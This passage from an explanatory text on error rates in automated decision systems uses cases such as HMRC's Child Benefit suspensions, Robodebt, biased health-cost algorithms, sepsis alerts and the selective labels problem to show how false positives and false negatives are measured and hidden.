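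A model can also lead reviewers to examine fewer of the people it does not flag. After the Allegheny tool arrived, workers investigated more of the highest-scoring families and fewer of the low- and moderate-scoring ones. The share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow. Workers still investigated around 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores. An agency that investigated only flagged families would lose this chance to catch the model's false negatives.

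The office has to check some unflagged claims to find the ineligible claimants the model missed, and this takes a lot of work when they are rare. Only 20 of its 9,330 unflagged claimants are ineligible. A random check of 500 would find about one of them, and a third of the time it would find none. Checking every claim that scored between 0.4 and 0.6 would find 12, as lowering the threshold did, but the other eight are spread among 8,338 claims with lower scores.

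Officers who know that the model flagged every claim in their queue have a reason to be suspicious before they open a file. If the office adds some randomly chosen unflagged claims without marking them, officers have to judge each claim on its evidence, and the office can see how often they refuse people whose claims the model didn't flag.

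## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged?

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. Most of them still lived in the UK and were entitled to the money. HMRC's figures for its error rate have varied widely, depending on which claimants it counted and when.

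### Flights out with no flight back

Around 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each other child at 2026-27 rates. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. HMRC checks eligibility when a family first claims but may have no further contact until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving payments for years.

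In a 2024 pilot to find such families, HMRC sent the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office returned the details of those who, according to airline data, had been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew this data had weaknesses, which the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes. Airlines send in passengers' details before a flight, so a person who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. The pilot also used only flight data, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry or train appeared never to have returned.

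Staff therefore looked up each match in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which records wages from employers, and dropped 527 of the 4,183 claimants because they still seemed to be working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

In HMRC's pilot, 39% of the suspended claimants were eligible. These wrongly suspended people made up about 0.7% of the 200,000 in the sample. HMRC expected a wrong suspension to cause a small administrative burden, and it preferred this to asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility. It expected the full programme to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. At the pilot's rates, the programme would also have suspended about 47,000 eligible families.

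### Three changes after the pilot

HMRC had planned to run the wider programme with experienced staff, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, decided that the employment check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. The check was valuable because wage records are independent of flight records. The people running the programme agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) says that the check was "inadvertently omitted", which is hard to reconcile with the decision made at the workshop.

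The Home Office's search period also grew from 12 months to five years. HMRC had not planned this and did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because about the same share of claimants matched as before. A longer search gives more chances for a missing return flight to count against someone. It can also pick up a trip that a parent took before the child was born.

The third change was a longer form, meant to identify people who could keep Child Benefit after moving to Europe under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union. HMRC sent it to everyone whose trip was to a country in the European Economic Area, who it believes were most of the claimants. The form had 73 questions over 14 pages, compared with 14 questions over 5 pages in the pilot, and HMRC had not tested it. Claimants had to find travel tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school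 and a medical record.

Two of these changes affected Simon Pilbrow, a Tesco employee. According to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, he took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying out of and back into Heathrow. Two years later, HMRC told him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his payments. A 12-month search would not have covered the holiday, and the employment check would probably have found his wages. Other people had never left the country, including a mother mentioned in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, who did not board because her child had a seizure at the departure gate.

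### Who took the decision to stop the money?

HMRC says that staff, not software, decided to open enquiries, suspend payments and end claims. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, wrote in November 2025 that "no automated decisions are taken by HMRC to end entitlement", according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025).

That is probably accurate, but it doesn't show how much protection the staff gave. The Home Office supplied 40,537 matches for the rollout. After the employment check was removed, the remaining checks before suspension, such as whether a claimant had died or worked abroad for the government, removed only 5% of matches. In the busiest week, staff opened 5,240 enquiries and suspended payment on each. They had little information that could contradict the travel data, so having a person make the decision could not prevent many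 errors. If HMRC had not stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, the same process would have reached about 14,700 more claimants.

### Weeks without payment

HMRC realised in mid-October that something was wrong, because calls were rising and journalists and MPs had begun to ask questions. Complaints about Child Benefit, its usual warning sign, had not risen. Staff then ran a simpler employment check on everyone whose payments they had suspended, and by mid-November HMRC had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It let others confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, and it paid eligible families the money they had missed.

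By mid-November HMRC had finished 76% of the enquiries into people it found eligible. By the end of December it had finished 93%, which left about 1,000 eligible families with an open enquiry. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long the average family went without money. Some claimants told journalists about the stress of losing income without warning and of handing over medical and bank records to prove that they lived in the UK.

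By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. Claimants had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, so the low total, which HMRC cited as evidence about claimants' experience, mostly measures how many people did that. Fewer than 1 in 250 of the eligible claimants received anything beyond their missed payments.

### Northern Ireland

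People in Northern Ireland often fly from Dublin, in the Republic of Ireland, and cross the land border by bus or car without passport checks. A Belfast mother who flew to Italy from Belfast and returned through Dublin therefore appeared to have emigrated.

Marks (2026) told MPs in a letter of 2 September that HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them (90%) eligible. In the rest of the UK, about 60% were eligible. HMRC had earlier put the number of Northern Ireland cases at 346.

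Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot may have included too few people from Northern Ireland, probably about 140, for the problem to show (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). But 140 cases would usually be enough to reveal a gap this large. About 54 of them would have been eligible at the pilot's overall rate, compared with about 126 at the rate later seen in Northern Ireland. The employment check may have hidden some of the difference, and an analyst would also have had to break down the results by place to see it.

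### The second rollout

HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026, opening 50 a week at first. It now checks wage records before it contacts anyone, uses data on ferries and Channel Tunnel trains as well as flights, and leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travel to the Republic. Claimants have a month to reply, and their payments continue during that time. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends payment and allows another month before it decides. The form has 15 questions, and most people answer only some of them.

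A wrongly flagged family may still have to find documents, but it keeps its income if it replies in time. The employment check still cannot help people who are self-employed or living on benefits. By 27 July 2026 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, almost half of them with a finding of ineligibility. It has since moved the programme into normal operation. Marks expects the programme to save less than the £350 million first forecast. HMRC is again considering a longer search period, this time with a check that the absence did not come before the claim.

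### One exercise, many error rates

HMRC and its auditors have published several figures for how often flagged claimants were ineligible. The second-to-last row shows the result of applying the method behind the pilot's 61% figure to the first rollout, using the auditors' counts.

| What the figure covers | Share found ineligible |
|---|---|
| Pilot enquiries, as first reported | nearly 75% |
| Pilot enquiries, after later corrections | 61% (2,245 of 3,656) |
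| Pilot matches, including those the employment check removed | 54% (2,245 of 4,183) |
| First rollout, cases closed by December 2025 | 8% (1,000 of 13,800) |
| First rollout, cases closed by February 2026 | 41% (9,600 of 23,300) |
| First rollout, cases closed by July 2026 | 39% (9,300 of 23,700) |
| First rollout, without people cleared by the employment check | about 49% (9,010 of 18,467) |
| Second rollout, cases closed by July 2026 | almost half of about 650 |

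The rise from 8% to 41% came from the order in which HMRC closed cases. Eligible families had a strong reason to call, and HMRC could close their cases within weeks. People who had moved abroad had no reason to reply and might never have seen the letter, so their cases stayed open. In December, 10,000 enquiries were still unresolved. Over the next two months, the number of people found ineligible rose by 8,600, while the number found eligible rose by 900. The second rollout's figure is also early, based on about a sixth of the cases, and could change in the same way.

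Most of those late findings probably depended on the claimant's failure to reply. Marks told MPs in January 2026 that in 5,600 open cases the claimant had not answered letters or calls and was "deemed to have left the country". HMRC's process was to end payments to people who did not respond. Neither the auditors' report nor Marks's September letter gives the number of the 9,300 ineligible claimants who never replied. If all 5,600 are among them, they make up 60% of the total, and only about 16% of closed cases ended in a finding of ineligibility based on more than the travel record and a missing reply.

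A missing reply is some evidence that a family has left, but eligible people also miss letters, fall ill or give up on a long form. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal. In the first rollout, about 300 people had asked HMRC to reconsider by the end of April, and the number found ineligible has since fallen a little. People who never saw the letter may not know they can appeal.

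HMRC may also have wrongly cleared some claimants. Once claimants could confirm their eligibility by telephone, some who had emigrated could have kept their benefit by saying they had not. The auditors think telephone confirmation probably made the check easier to pass. As with the fraud model for Universal Credit advances, the label records how an official closed the case, which may differ from the truth.

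HMRC also had to correct its counts. In January, Marks told MPs that 71% of the 23,794 claimants were eligible and just under 5% were not. HMRC later found that it had included cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The National Audit Office announced that HMRC had suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants. That figure can mislead because it leaves out 5,327 people who also lost their payments for a time and were cleared by the late employment check. Including them brings the total to more than 14,000.

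The pilot's 61% and the first rollout's 39% therefore can't be compared directly, because the pilot removed people in work before it started counting. Measured the same way, the rates are 61% and about 49%. The remaining gap could come from the five-year search, the easier telephone confirmation or the weaker employment check, but the published figures are not detailed enough to separate their effects.

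The false negative rate is unknown because HMRC investigated only people whose records the Home Office sent back, not the other 195,738 in the pilot's sample. Some of those others could have emigrated by ferry or through Dublin without appearing in the flight data. The new rule for Northern Ireland will protect many eligible families, but it may also cause HMRC to miss some people who have moved.

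### When the rule itself is wrong

HMRC's mistakes came mainly from incomplete data and from treating a missing return flight as a sign of emigration, so better records and an independent check reduced them. Three earlier scandals happened mainly because officials or software applied a wrong rule to people's records. Predicting more accurately who was cheating would not have corrected that rule.

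Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money back from people who had received welfare. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme often took a person's yearly income from tax office records and divided it by 26. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden income while on benefits, even though they correctly reported none. Recipients had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from years before.

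The government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone could not legally establish a debt. In 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, heard from the mothers of two men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme. It reported in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

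In the Netherlands, the tax authority that kept the FSV blacklist also paid childcare benefit. It used a risk model to choose which claims to examine, and the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. This was a discriminatory prediction error, and the data protection regulator imposed a separate fine of €2.75 million for it. But the legal rule caused much of the harm. If parents had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of their own contribution, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Even a correctly flagged parent could therefore face a penalty far out of proportion to their mistake. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

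A Dutch parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000. Parents with larger losses can claim more, but assessing those claims has taken years.

Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud decisions in October 2013. Its software, MiDAS, compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two disagreed, often to an online account they no longer used. If a claimant didn't reply, the missing reply counted as evidence, as it did at HMRC, and the software could find them guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit. A mismatch can result from an employer's mistake or a claimant's honest one, so it does not prove intent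 to deceive.

The state later reviewed the decisions made up to August 2015. Of 40,195 fraud findings that the software made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff involvement may have reduced errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. The state refunded the money it had wrongly taken. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024.

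### What detention does to a defendant

Back pay can restore at least part of a wrongly withheld benefit. A defendant jailed because of a wrong prediction loses time, and detention can also change the result of the criminal case.

*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) estimates the effect of detention in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, where defendants come before stricter or more lenient bail judges largely by chance. Simply comparing detained defendants with released ones would not isolate this effect, because judges tend to detain people who face stronger evidence or more serious charges. Among defendants whose release depended on which judge they got, release within three days of the bail hearing lowered the probability of conviction by 14 percentage points, about a quarter, mostly because fewer pleaded guilty. Release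 also raised the probability of having a formal job three to four years later by 9.4 percentage points.

Detention prevented some crime while defendants were in jail but increased crime afterwards, with no clear net effect. The public may therefore gain little even from detentions that look justified at the time.

In *Distortion of Justice* (2018), Stevenson found that pretrial detention in Philadelphia made conviction 13% more likely, largely because people pleaded guilty who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped. Pleading guilty to a minor charge can be the quickest way to get out of jail. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson compared similar defendants in Harris County, Texas, in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017). Those who were detained were 25% more likely to plead guilty and 43% more likely to be sentenced to jail than those who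 were released. In *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021), Dobbie and Yang estimated that a detained person loses about $29,000 in earnings and benefits over a working life.

If the 2018 averages hold for people detained in error, every 1,000 wrongful detentions would lead to about 140 extra convictions and leave about 94 fewer people in formal work a few years later. The averages may not hold, because they describe defendants on whom judges disagree. Those defendants probably resemble people just above a risk threshold more than people given a very high score because of a faulty record. No study can identify which detained people would have committed no crime if released, because they were in jail. But being in jail causes the job loss and the pressure to plead guilty, whether or not the prediction was right. Courts' risk scores commonly count past convictions, so a conviction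 that resulted from a wrongful detention can also raise the defendant's score after the next arrest.

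## What happens to people whom the system misses?

A patient whom a hospital's software wrongly rates as low risk usually has nothing to object to. She may not know that the software scored her, so she doesn't complain, and the hospital's files show only that nobody offered her extra care. If she becomes seriously ill a year later, she and her doctors will probably blame the disease. By contrast, a family whose Child Benefit HMRC wrongly suspended could see that the money had stopped and phone HMRC.

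Organisations therefore learn much more about false positives than about false negatives. If the imaginary benefit office raised its threshold, it would receive fewer complaints because it would investigate fewer eligible people, and the additional ineligible people it missed would not complain. If a hospital raised its threshold, the additional people it missed would be sick patients.

### A programme that predicted cost instead of illness

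Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

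Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their blood pressure was also higher and their diabetes more severe.

The software used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, even for people with insurance, and that distrust or poor treatment keeps some Black patients away. The software correctly predicted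 lower spending for Black patients, and hospitals took this to mean lower need.

The error came from the choice of label. A very sick patient who spends little is a true negative if the label is cost, but a false negative if the label is illness. An auditor who compared the scores with cost would have found almost nothing wrong. One who counted selections might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the people automatically selected. The software selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients, but they were so much sicker that it should have selected them even more often.

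The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps relied on patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict. The researchers also trained new models on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Those results give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve.

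| What the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, but the share stayed far below 46.5%. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the first model.

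Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band would have given 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then began working with the company, unpaid, on a better version. The 84% reduction was calculated from past data, so it does not measure how many more sick patients later got help.

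As soon as the study appeared, two New York State officials wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum developed the software, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019). They wanted Optum to stop using it or produce evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In 2021 Obermeyer, his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan and others published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organisations to write down what each algorithm should predict and compare that with what it actually predicts.

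### Sepsis that nobody diagnosed

Some labels depend on a doctor's diagnosis, so they leave out patients whom doctors also overlook. Sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study cited by Liu and colleagues, reports that the Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of sepsis cases. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised alerts on 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in good time, so the alerts identified delayed treatment in 7% of all sepsis cases.

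Epic, which makes the model, had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. The figure was 63% in the Michigan test, and guessing would give 50%. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that this amounts to predicting "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians". A patient whose sepsis doctors never diagnosed would count as not having it in such data, and a model can score well by using signs that a doctor is already worried.

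Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. With thresholds set so that each version found 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. By August 2025 the new version was running in 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

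The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit, before a blood count was ready, because the new version can't score them reliably. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the share of cases that the model found there from 60% to about 42%, although some of them may have been so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert.

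The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients meet this definition and the model finds 60 of them. If another 20 had sepsis that neither the model nor the clinicians noticed, the real false negative rate would be 60 out of 120, or 50%, but the published rate would be 40%.

Alerts can distort the label too, because a doctor who sees one may order the culture and antibiotics that make it count as correct. This effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the four health systems switched versions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided it by running the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing anyone the scores (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Across 198,494 visits in 2024,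 at a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model found 82% of sepsis cases. It flagged 21% of visits, and 11% of the flagged visits were sepsis cases.

These figures use the definition of sepsis the model was trained on, which gave 5,832 cases. The US government's definition for national surveillance gave 3,881, and a definition based on its hospital quality rules gave 2,366. The same unflagged patient can therefore be a false negative in one report and a true negative in another.

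False alarms can also cause misses, because a nurse who has dismissed many of them may well dismiss a true alert too. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, but only about 4% of alerts were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the original model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

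Researchers have not yet shown that the new version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that linked Epic's model to fewer deaths. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts and reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital afterward. Dutta and colleagues doubt the result because greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

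### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

A model that misses many patients may still be useful if doctors would miss more without it. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied the mistakes emergency doctors make when deciding which patients to send for a stress test or cardiac catheterisation, which can reveal a blocked artery. They trained a model to predict a patient's risk from the information available at the time, and looked for cases where the doctors' choices did not match the predicted risk.

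One study compared doctors' testing decisions with a model's risk ratings and found mistakes in both directions. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and those patients got little benefit. They also left many high-risk patients untested. A hospital cannot know what a test would have shown in someone who never had one, so the researchers looked at what happened to the untested patients afterward. Those at high risk went on to have serious heart problems, and some died.

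Doctors might have had good reasons not to test these patients, such as frailty that the records did not capture. To check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared emergency shifts that test more people with shifts that test fewer. Patients do not choose their shift, so those who arrive on different shifts should be similar. High-risk patients did better when they arrived on a shift that tested more, which suggests that the untested ones would have benefited from testing.

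Telling doctors to test less would reduce wasted tests but could leave even more high-risk patients untested, so doctors need to change which patients they test. The researchers think doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain, which makes high-risk patients with less typical symptoms easier to overlook.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

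The heart-attack study found missed cases by searching old records. Breast screening programmes can plan the search in advance, because they know whom they have screened and when the next appointment is due. They count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next round, or within two years after a woman's last scheduled screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. With about 53,000 women in each group,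 the published rates imply roughly the following counts.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The false negative rate fell from 26.2% to 19.5% with no rise in false alarms. Most of the improvement came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a fall of 12%, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

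Two random groups of this size should contain nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors found about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that ordinary screening missed and that were still undiagnosed, so its real false negative rate was probably higher than 26.2%. Some of these tumours may have grown too slowly ever to harm anyone, but the AI group's advantage was in invasive cancers, which are less likely to be harmless than in situ cancers, those that have not spread into surrounding tissue.

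Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of misses. They leave out slow tumours that one screening misses and the next catches, and they include fast ones that began to grow after a clear scan. But the same rule applied to both groups, so the comparison is fair even if neither rate is exact.

### The borrower who would have repaid

A lender's model usually flags people who are likely to default, so refusing an applicant who would have repaid is a false positive. Her position is still much like the missed patient's, because the system failed to recognise that she qualified for something she needed. She knows that the lender refused her, and in the United States the lender has to tell her why. But she cannot prove that she would have repaid a loan she never had, just as a jailed defendant cannot prove that he would have stayed out of trouble.

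A lender can refuse many good borrowers even if its model is accurate. With the costs in the German loan dataset, a bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1/6. If 1,000 applicants each have a 20% chance, the bank refuses them all, although about 800 would have repaid and nobody can tell which ones. Lending to all of them would cost the bank 1,000 units in defaults and earn it 800, so refusing them makes commercial sense.

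The label can add to the problem, as it did in the health programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that credit scores predict outcomes related to income, so they carry over inequalities in employment and pay. An applicant who earns little because employers treated her unfairly may also find it harder to borrow.

An interval cancer, one diagnosed between routine screenings, can show that the last screening missed a tumour. The nearest equivalent for a refused borrower is getting a loan from another lender and repaying it, which suggests that the first lender was wrong to refuse her. If every lender uses the same score, she may never get that loan.

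## Why does an auditor see the outcome for only some people, and what does that do to error rates?

A lender's files hold repayment histories only for people who got loans, so an auditor can't tell from even well-kept files how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid. Court and employer records have the same gap. An error rate calculated from such records covers only people with known outcomes, and it can differ greatly from the rate among everyone the system judged.

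### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective when earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant, and the people judges release are not a random sample of defendants.

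Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, put this in one line. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if a defendant would miss court or get arrested for a new crime after release, and 0 otherwise. Let $D$, which stood for the institution's decision in the notation of Liu and colleagues too, be 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not. The court's record is then

$$Y = D \times Y^*.$$

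For a released defendant, the record matches $Y^*$. For a detained defendant, it is 0 whatever $Y^*$ is, because someone in jail has no chance to miss court. A 0 can therefore mean that the defendant was released and came to court or that the defendant was detained, and an auditor needs to see $D$ to tell which. Arnold and his co-authors studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released 73% of defendants. In the other 160,000 or so cases, there is no record of what the defendant would have done if released.

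An auditor computes the observed error rate only on people who have a label, while the true error rate covers everyone the system is applied to.

A missing outcome may exist without anyone having looked for it, or it may never come to exist, a distinction that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) draws in passing. An untested patient either has a tumour or does not, and a later scan could show which. But if nobody made a loan, there are no repayments to look up.

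### Which errors leave no trace

The table assumes that officials follow the flag. For hiring, a flag here means a prediction that the applicant would do the job badly.

| | Who has a label | Error that shows up | Error that leaves no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Defendants whom judges released | False negative: a released defendant who commits a crime | False positive: a detained defendant who would have stayed out of trouble |
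| Lending | Applicants who got a loan | False negative: a borrower who defaults | False positive: a refused applicant who would have repaid |
| Hiring | People the firm hired | False negative: a new employee who does badly | False positive: a rejected applicant who would have done well |
| Medical testing | Patients whom doctors tested | False positive: a flagged patient whose test is clear | False negative: an untested patient who has the disease |
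| Fraud enquiries | Claimants whom officers investigated | False positive: an eligible claimant whom the enquiry clears | False negative: an ineligible claimant whom nobody investigated |

In bail, lending and hiring, people who are flagged are detained or rejected, so an auditor never learns what they would have done and can't see which flags were false positives. In medical testing and fraud enquiries, a flag triggers the check that reveals the outcome, which leaves false negatives hidden among the people who weren't flagged. The group with known outcomes can be very small, as in HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, where staff investigated 3,656 of 200,000 families, or fewer than 2%.

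Visible and invisible errors often hurt different people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a lender can see defaults, which mostly hurt the lender, but not wrongful refusals, which mostly hurt applicants. A lender that adjusts its model using its own records will get better at avoiding losses but won't learn which rejected applicants it should have approved.

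D'Amour ran into this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. The company had records of its loan officers' past decisions and of repayments. If the model would have refused someone whom an officer had approved, he could check whether that person repaid. But there was no repayment record for anyone the officers had refused, including people the model would have approved. He could therefore use the data to test a model that was stricter than the officers, but not easily to find out whether a more generous one would widen access to credit or ruin the lender, which the company also needed to know.

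### When the system itself decides who gets a label

The distortion is greatest when the rule under audit made every decision. Suppose a lender refuses everyone its model flags and approves everyone else. Each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, 800 of whom would repay. The model wrongly flags 80 of those 800 in group A (10%) and 320 in group B (40%), so it falls far short of equal opportunity.

The auditor has repayment records for 720 good borrowers from group A and 480 from group B. The model flagged none of them, because the people it flagged never got loans. The observed false positive rate is therefore 0% in both groups, even though the actual rates differ by 30 points.

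Valdrighi and his co-authors prove that the gap in equal opportunity among accepted people is always zero by construction, whatever the rule does to everybody else. Two other fairness measures, one of which compares the share of qualified people in each group, can show a gap among accepted people, but finding none there does not guarantee that there is none in the whole population. A developer who trains a system to shrink the gap among accepted people could therefore end up with one that hides unfairness, because it might learn to accept people who look alike across groups while the groups it chose from remain very different.

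The imaginary benefit office has the opposite problem if it investigates only flagged claims. Its labels cover 180 ineligible claimants and 490 eligible ones, all of them flagged, so its observed false negative rate is 0% and its observed false positive rate is 100%. The true rates are 10% and 5%. If the office also investigated a random 1% of the unflagged claims, about 93 people, and the auditor pooled them with the flagged claims without weighting, the observed false positive rate would still be about 84%, because the 93 people represent more than 9,000 but would count only as 93.

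### A gap that does not exist

Most systems fall between these extremes, because officials follow some flags and ignore others. Suppose a court's tool scores 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, and 300 in each group would commit a crime if released. Over all 1,000 people in each group, the tool has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, so it satisfies equalized odds. It correctly flags 210 people in each group and wrongly flags 140.

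In group A, judges ignore the tool and detain 10% of all defendants. In group B, they detain 60% of flagged defendants and 10% of the rest. Assume for now that judges have no information about who would offend other than the flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would offend | 189 of 210 released | 84 of 210 released |
| Flagged, would not offend | 126 of 140 released | 56 of 140 released |
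| Not flagged, would offend | 81 of 90 released | 81 of 90 released |
| Not flagged, would not offend | 504 of 560 released | 504 of 560 released |
| Observed false positive rate | 20% (126 of 630) | 10% (56 of 560) |
| Observed false negative rate | 30% (81 of 270) | 49% (81 of 165) |
| Observed positive predictive value | 60% (189 of 315) | 60% (84 of 140) |

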